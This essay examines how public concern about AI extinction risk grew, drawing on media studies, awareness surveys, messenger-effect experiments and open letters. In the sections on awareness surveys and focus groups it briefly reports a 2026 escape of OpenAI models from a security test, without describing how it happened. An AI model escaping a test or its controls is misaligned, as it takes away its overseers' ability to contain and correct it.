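The share of articles that mentioned AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, five years before Hawking's interview. Fast and Horvitz were not sure why, but they noted that neural networks had begun to work much better and that a front-page story had described a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computers. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he is not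 a neutral judge of its importance. Still, the story shows that AI researchers could get this worry onto a front page without a celebrity.

The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI also rose, more than tripling between the 1980s and the end of the period. A 2015 article that Fast and Horvitz quote explains the problems that "lead people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", so at least one journalist used the two men to introduce the subject.

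There is too little data to tell whether the fear of losing control of AI jumped in late 2014 or had been growing since 2009. In thirty years of articles, the workers marked only 231 mentions of it, or about eight a year. A mention counted if just one of the three workers noticed it, and when Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so the rise was not limited to one newspaper. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

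By 2018 AI was a routine subject in the British press, and most of the coverage was about business. *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's study for the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry's new products (including running shoes and sex robots), announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government.

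Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a large share for one person. But this figure includes every mention of him, and he was also selling cars with driver-assistance software and had co-founded OpenAI, so the share that reported his warnings must have been smaller. British newspaper readers in 2018 were much more likely to see AI presented as a product than as a threat to civilisation.

*The news framing of artificial intelligence*, a computer analysis of 3,098 news items, found that coverage became more critical over time. The risks it tracks are surveillance, biased data, cyberattacks and disinformation. Hawking and Musk had said little about these, so their warnings can hardly explain much of the change.

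Manikonda and Kambhampati (2018), in *Tweeting AI*, complained that media coverage of AI was often dominated by "a few people with outsized megaphones", and studied Twitter to see what other people thought. They compared about 33,000 people who used hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata with 9,851 people whose profiles suggested they worked on AI. Both groups used more positive than negative language.

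Manikonda and Kambhampati concluded that the experts were more negative than the public, but their own figures suggest that the experts were, if anything, more positive. The experts used more emotional language of both kinds, scoring 3.25 for positive and 0.60 for negative, against 0.82 and 0.248 for everyone else. Their ratio of positive to negative was about 5.4 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 for the others.

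The study offers little evidence about the effect of the 2014 warnings, because the general group's tweets all date from February 2017, according to an earlier version of the paper (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017). The largest share of those tweets, 37%, concerned the effects of automation on the future, with words such as "jobs" and "business". The word "elon" was typical of tweets about AI in industry, alongside "google" and "selfdriving", and not of tweets about the myths and rise of AI. These users were not very representative of the public, since their most common occupations were manager, entrepreneur and consultant.

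### What comes to mind unprompted

Counting articles and tweets shows what people publish, which may differ from what the public remembers. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has tested public recall by asking Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware, while "technology" is too vague to count. The question does not mention AI, so it cannot prompt that answer.

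Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of all five surveys. The last column below is calculated from those results.

| Survey | Listed AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | 1.25 points |

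The Observatory surveyed about 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. With a sample of that size, chance alone could put the latest figure off by five points either way. The three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 may be due to chance, but the ten-point rise in 2026 is probably real. Otto, who reported the 24% result for the Observatory, called the survey "a rough measurement method" and admitted that some participants did not take the questions seriously. People on Prolific also spend a lot of time online and have probably answered other surveys about AI, so the share in the whole population may well be lower.

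The 7% figure is the most relevant to Hawking and Musk. Eight years after their warnings, and just after the release of ChatGPT, 93% of participants left AI off their lists. Many of them had probably heard the warnings. Fast and Horvitz cite a British Science Association poll from 2015 in which one person in three believed that the rise of AI threatened humanity. But it is easier to agree that something is dangerous when a pollster names it than to think of it unprompted, and each list had only three places, which could also go to nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The warnings seem to have made the idea familiar without making it one of people's main fears.

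Several things could explain the rise in early 2023. Millions of people were trying ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and later that month Musk and many others signed the letter asking for a pause. The surveys cannot show how much each contributed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI between its two rounds of interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. That timing fits ChatGPT well as an explanation, but the surge was in interest in AI generally, not specifically in its risks.

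The next twelve months are a better test of what warnings can do. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the danger. Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. By April 2024 the share who listed AI had risen by only three percentage points. If warnings from eminent people were the main cause of awareness, that share should have risen sharply over the year.

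The share rose much faster in the first eight months of 2026. The Observatory suggests that this was due to faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", with the heavy media coverage that followed. The events of that summer included the escape of OpenAI's models from a security test, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Neri and Cozman had found no real incident of this kind behind the fears of the 2010s. The Observatory's explanation is plausible, but it has no results between December and August, so some or all of the rise may have come before the incident.

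### Insiders speak first

In 2014, most of the public heard about AI risk from Hawking and Musk, and the leaders of AI laboratories signed FLI's letter afterwards. In September 2026, the warning came first from inside a laboratory, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* on 9 September.

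Three days later, Dario Amodei published his essay asking for a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. On 25 September, NBC released excerpts from an interview in which Gates spoke of AI causing "a billion deaths", according to Scribner (2026) in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*. By then the subject had been in the headlines for more than two weeks, so his interview cannot have started the wave of attention, though it may have prolonged it.

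The contrast with 2014 is only partial. Russell was an AI researcher when he wrote the Independent article with Hawking. In August 2026, before Coxon resigned, Gates published a memo in which he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. Yet the resignation of Coxon, a much less famous man, set off the September debate.

Coxon's inside knowledge does not explain this by itself, because other insiders had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with two similar posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American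 government to support tools for pacing development, but it did not get a comparable reaction either.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right. Between February and September, most Americans came to oppose new data centres, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Several of his former colleagues also backed him immediately.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident, when one post happens to become visible before similar ones. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't show whether Coxon was right. The same may have happened in 2014, when Hawking and Musk spoke just as AI was starting to produce impressive results. Another prominent person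 might have drawn similar attention then.

Polls after the resignation found widespread worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But a single poll cannot show that worry has grown, and a question that mentions human survival will produce a much higher figure than the Observatory's open question.

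The rise in concern seems to have been far from universal. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same incidents and could read the same warnings, so party politics, and not only famous speakers or alarming events, probably influenced who took the warnings seriously. Experiments that change only the speaker are a better test of whether the speaker matters.

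### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the attention has done damage. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have raised similar objections. So has Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, which had its own reasons to play down the danger.

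Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the objection step by step. Critics attribute four effects to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn the discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

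If the talk has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm that AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction included academics and others with no AI company to protect. One of them, Uuk, works for FLI, which has campaigned on existential risk for years, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. Its treatment of investment is also too brief, since fear of AI was one reason Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

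*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

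Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the June experiment asked about all three.

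The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen below those of the control group. The results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
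|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in February, clear | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in May, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in May, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

"Uncertain" means the result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the critics, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

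This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make ordinary people forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint, which concerns how politicians, editors and donors use limited time and money. Participants can rate both kinds of danger highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot use that time to discuss discrimination. The experiments also measured opinions only once, after a short exposure, rather than after years of such coverage. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

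Merve Hickok's complaint that the quarrel over AI safety has pushed civil rights aside therefore remains unresolved, because it concerns policymakers. In the press, though, product news probably took more attention away from biased algorithms than warnings of extinction like Hawking's did. Fast and Horvitz found that worries about ethics and lost jobs grew in recent years along with worries about losing control. In Brennen and Nielsen's sample, product news and company announcements made up well over half of the coverage, and journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problems it was claimed to solve.

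Some people who want the public to worry about extinction now think they should talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, worked better in their tests. Ten months after they published this, Coxon's resignation showed that a warning about extinction can reach an enormous audience, but it is not yet clear whether that audience will stay interested.

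## Does it matter who gives the warning?

To settle the question, researchers could show the same warning about AI to several randomly chosen groups, changing only the name at the top. One group would see Hawking's name, another Musk's, another the name of an AI researcher they had never heard of, and another no name. A control group would read about something else.

No published study seems to have tested whether a warning about AI has a different effect when it comes from Hawking, Musk or Gates. The closest experiments compare sources who are not famous, and in those the source made far less difference than the content. But Americans' politics probably affect which speakers they believe, and an average across all readers can hide that.

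### What a fair test needs

The *messenger effect* is the difference in persuasion that comes from who delivers a message, with the content held fixed. Suppose people in the control group put the chance of extinction from AI at 14%, readers of an unsigned warning at 20%, and readers of the same warning under Hawking's name at 22%. The text would then account for six points of the increase and Hawking's name for two. Without the group that read the unsigned version, researchers might attribute all eight points to Hawking's name.

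If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when people guess at percentages, a study would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as two points. Researchers would also need to look at Democrats and Republicans separately. If Musk's name added five points among Republicans and took away five among Democrats, the average effect would be close to zero, and researchers who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that his name made no difference.

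### Same words, different source

In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. Some students thought an article about atomic submarines came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, the net number of students who moved toward the article's position was more than three times as high when the source was a trusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. If warnings about AI work the same way, a famous name may help at first but matter much less after a month.

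The best recent experiment on AI found almost no messenger effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI can save energy and two described how much energy it uses. One text in each pair came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the texts changed that rating as follows:

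| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the messenger moved people by two points at most, compared with about 50 for changing the content. The scientist's warning raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points, versus 5.4 for the two warnings combined, but that difference could be due to chance.

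The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI in it. The researchers measured about 14 outcomes, each with a positive and a negative message, so chance alone would probably produce one or two such results. They also cite an earlier experiment on household heating, which used four kinds of messenger and found that the framing mattered but the messenger did not.

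This is good evidence that readers don't care much whether they hear about research from a scientist or a reporter, but weaker evidence about the effect of a warning from Hawking. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority, and neither used a person whom readers already admired or disliked. The subject was also energy use, and most people can imagine what evidence about that looks like. They may depend more on the speaker's judgment when the subject is extinction.

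A second experiment used sources that were further apart. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether people resist an argument once they know a machine wrote it, since many say they trust AI sources less than human ones. The 1,601 participants read the same kind of policy message with a label crediting an AI model, a label crediting a human policy expert, or no label. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. The topics were not AI risk, but the result is a reason to be careful with polls about trust, because people may say they distrust a source and still accept its argument.

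### The Hawking clip

The study most often cited as evidence that famous speakers are persuasive lacks most features of a fair test. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each, with American and Dutch participants. As in the Observatory's awareness surveys, participants listed likely causes of human extinction. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause it in the next century. They then watched a video or read an article and answered the same questions again.

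The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their lists or moved it up, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. The items included a video of Musk with "LAST WARNING" in its title, a CNN clip about Hawking's warning and a CNBC article mostly about Hawking.

The CNN clip did especially well. One reader of the summary suggested that this was because Hawking had a reputation as a genius and, unlike Musk, was not politically divisive. Another reader replied that Hawking is not the main speaker. From 1:20 until the clip ends at 5:51, CNN interviews James Barrat, the author who had pointed out what later writers cut from Good's argument. The second reader thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the result. The clip also mentions Musk, so anyone who credits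 its success to Hawking has to explain why Barrat and Musk made no difference.

The CNBC article also weakens that explanation, because it was mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable effects. This comparison is imperfect too, though, because videos generally did better than articles in Georgiadis's surveys, so the format could have reduced the article's effects.

Georgiadis also had no control group, which she needed because her first set of questions asked everyone about extinction from AI. The idea was already in their heads when they made their second list, so some of them would probably have added AI even after watching something unrelated. With only 50 people per item, chance could move an item's score by about 13 points in either direction, so part of the gap between the best and worst items is probably noise. Her surveys show fairly convincingly that people raise their estimates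 just after seeing a warning, but they can't show how much of the rise came from the warning, let alone from the speaker.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and suggested that trusted outlets were more effective at raising awareness. An item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of participants, while two from Fox News did so in about 30%. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox. The Observatory also noted that several of the more successful items featured well-known people or university professors, which may have helped.

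Other results from the same round fit this explanation badly. The Fox video raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about eight points, as much as The Economist did, and a second CNN video did much worse than CNN's Hawking clip. The round also tested two Time articles. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, while one by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about four. The magazine's reputation cannot explain that difference, and academic standing should have given the second article the larger effect, since Yampolskiy is a professor and Yudkowsky has no degree. Yudkowsky's article may have raised the estimate more because it was much more extreme. But both articles raised participants' level of concern by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, so the difference in estimates could also be due to chance,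 since the samples were small.

### An hour with a less famous speaker

A speaker can change people's estimates of AI risk without being famous. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then responded to counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

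The Harvard audience's mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers. The rise in the mean was about the same as the 6.8 points in Georgiadis's surveys, although the Harvard audience started from a much higher level and answered a question that assumed companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from seven bands, so it could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next.

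How people changed their estimates depended heavily on what they already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A famous person's advantage may therefore be mostly in reaching newcomers, who are the easiest to persuade and the least likely to attend a lecture on AI risk.

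The main weakness of the Harvard survey, like that of Georgiadis's, is that it had no control group. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison. Soares helped assess his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits, including that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

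### How much depends on the words?

Toscano and Stone took the speakers away altogether. In a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws, they showed American voters quotations from five prominent people without saying who they were. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, reported these levels of agreement:

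| Unnamed speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

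These figures don't measure the pope's influence, because nobody knew that they were agreeing with him. The quotations also make very different claims. It is hard to object to moral discernment, whereas almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen's quotation (31%) as agreed with it.

The survey would test whether the speaker matters if a second group read the same words with the names attached. Hawley's quotation would be the most interesting case, because his attack on a rich and powerful elite could easily appeal to Democrats who would reject it if they knew a Republican senator had said it.

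Toscano and Stone told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, chosen at random, held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Because the experiment measured support for the candidate, it doesn't show whether a politician can persuade voters to adopt a position.

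The subject of a warning also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues based their recommendation to talk about nearer harms on tests in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

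None of these messages used a famous speaker. Some appealed to consensus, which is a similar tactic because it also relies on who else believes a claim. Those appeals were less effective than concrete warnings about jobs and children, and the theme mattered more than the tactic. However, people had to rank the messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people who hear it alone.

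Tone also matters, which suggests one way a famous name might help. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posts as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The last group served as a control, as in Hoes and Gilardi's study. The frightening article raised risk perceptions the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

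Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. If a respected speaker can make an alarming claim more believable, the messenger effect should be larger for warnings of extinction than for the energy texts that Brodeur and colleagues used. That is still a guess, because Johanna did not vary the author. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain part of her results. She urged caution in interpreting them.

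### Three chief executives and one incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August 2026, that compared warnings from famous people with an account of a real event. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were in separate groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

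In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of that summer's OpenAI escape and the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and found that the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

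This is suggestive, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no sample sizes. All three speakers were also insiders, so a sceptical listener could suspect them of advertising how powerful their products were. Listeners might have responded differently to a warning from Gates or the pope.

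Even so, the conservatives' reaction makes sense. When the only evidence is that important people are worried, listeners have to trust those people. Listeners can judge an incident directly, so it does not matter much who describes it. In 2014, Hawking and Musk had no incident to point to and had to rely much more on their reputations.

It is also hard to tell whether disagreement among leaders weakens a warning. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the proposed pause in AI development, telling them that "some" technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it and that others opposed it. It estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's earlier polls, one of which had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Hearing that leaders were divided may have reduced support. But 60% were in favour when YouGov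 also included an opposing view in one version of its question, and the two organisations recruited different people, so the wording may not be the reason.

### Musk's politics

Musk is now a much more partisan figure than he was when he first warned about AI. He has since spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping to elect Donald Trump and worked in his administration. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), a January survey of 1,133 American adults, 34% had a favourable view of Musk and 54% an unfavourable one, including 38% who viewed him very unfavourably. Asked to pick words that described him, 36% chose "corrupt", 32% "right-wing", 27% "brilliant" and 4% "left-wing".

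When Musk warns about AI today, more than half of his American audience already dislikes him. Those who like him are probably mostly Republicans, and many of them distrust regulation. In the focus groups, conservatives accepted regulation only reluctantly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more rules. Musk may therefore be least popular with the people who would most readily support the government action he used to call for.

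YouGov asked whether people liked Musk, not whether they believed him about AI, so its poll is limited evidence of how they receive his warnings. If dislike were enough to ruin a warning, liberals should have rejected the first Engagious script, but conservatives were the ones who rejected it. Liberals may have ignored Musk and listened to Altman and Amodei, or they may have found a businessman who admits his own product is dangerous more believable than one who praises it. Testing each name separately would show which explanation is right.

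Another technology executive would not obviously be a better messenger than Musk. In a poll of young people that TechSpot reported after the Hugging Face incident, 30% trusted Musk, 31% trusted Altman and 24% trusted Amodei. Amodei has probably done more than either of the others to publicise the risks, but fewer young people may know who he is.

Americans say they would rather take advice from researchers. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, their choices included university and nonprofit AI researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody.

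Scientists also have a partisan problem, though a milder one than Musk's. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself is not a polarised issue. Even a physicist as admired as Hawking might now find one party more willing to listen than the other.

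## What do open letters with famous signatures achieve?

Open letters have brought AI risk a lot of publicity but have rarely achieved what they called for. The exception is the January 2015 letter, which called for more research. Within days, Musk pledged $10 million to fund it. In March 2023, another letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Many signatories wanted the public and politicians to pay attention and had never expected a pause.

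### Four texts and their signatories

FLI published the mildest of the four best-known texts in January 2015, after its Puerto Rico conference. The letter called the potential benefits of AI huge, asked for research on how to gain them while avoiding pitfalls, and did not mention extinction. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories.

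The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that asked for no particular action. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

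In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably.

| Text | AI researchers and company heads | Other famous names | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, research | Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, DeepMind's founders | Hawking, Musk | 11,251 |
| March 2023, pause | Yoshua Bengio, Russell | Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari | over 30,000 |
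| May 2023, extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Gates | hundreds |
| October 2025, superintelligence | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Richard Branson, will.i.am | 134,015 |

Musk appears among the other famous names in March 2023 because newspapers treated him that way, although he had already incorporated xAI.

### Whose names reached the headlines

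The organisers usually emphasised the researchers. FLI announced its first letter under the headline *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). But CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* began its list of signatories with Hawking, a physicist. In March 2023 Fortune's headline on a report by Kahn (2023) named Musk and Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. The May statement differed in that its best-known signatories included people who were building AI, such as Altman, whom Fortune named in its headline on Meyer (2023).

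News headlines about the October 2025 call to prohibit AI superintelligence gave more prominence to royalty and entertainers than to scientists. FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, listed Bengio and Hinton first. The Associated Press headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), included no AI researcher. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) referred to the researchers only by a nickname. Of the three news headlines, only Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named a scientist alongside Prince Harry.

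The famous names still mattered because one of the statement's two conditions is public support, and a prince, a rapper or a radio host is as entitled to an opinion on that question as a computer scientist. Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, agree on little else, so their signatures showed that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, though they added nothing to the scientific case that it is dangerous.

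### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

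Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. They shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast.

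Most of these signatories hoped to influence somebody. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and doubted that a thousand signatures would matter unless they did. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he signed because of the famous names, thinking the letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories."

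Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is small and biased towards academics, whose addresses are easy to find, and people willing to talk. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no company was going to pause. By then it was more comfortable for interviewees to say they had never expected a pause.

The most prominent people behind the letter later said they had not expected an immediate pause. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," Musk said in June, adding that he had wanted to put his view on the record (Fortune, 2023). In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

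When the letter appeared, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described it somewhat differently. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the "central hope" was that competing companies would pause and coordinate. FLI may have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but a reader in March would reasonably have taken it as a serious proposal. By September, Tegmark was judging the letter by the conversation it had started, which was a much easier standard to meet.

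### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a text. How much it reveals about their beliefs depends on how many people who disagreed would have signed anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher fears extinction from AI. If half of those who fear it would sign a statement, and only one in fifty of the others would, a signature raises that probability to 96%. If one in five of the others would sign, it rises only to 71%.

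The numbers are invented, but the comparison explains why the shortest text is the most informative about its signers' views. The May 2023 statement made one claim, and somebody who rejected it had little reason to sign. The pause letter made many claims and proposals, and the interviews show that people signed it while rejecting most of them.

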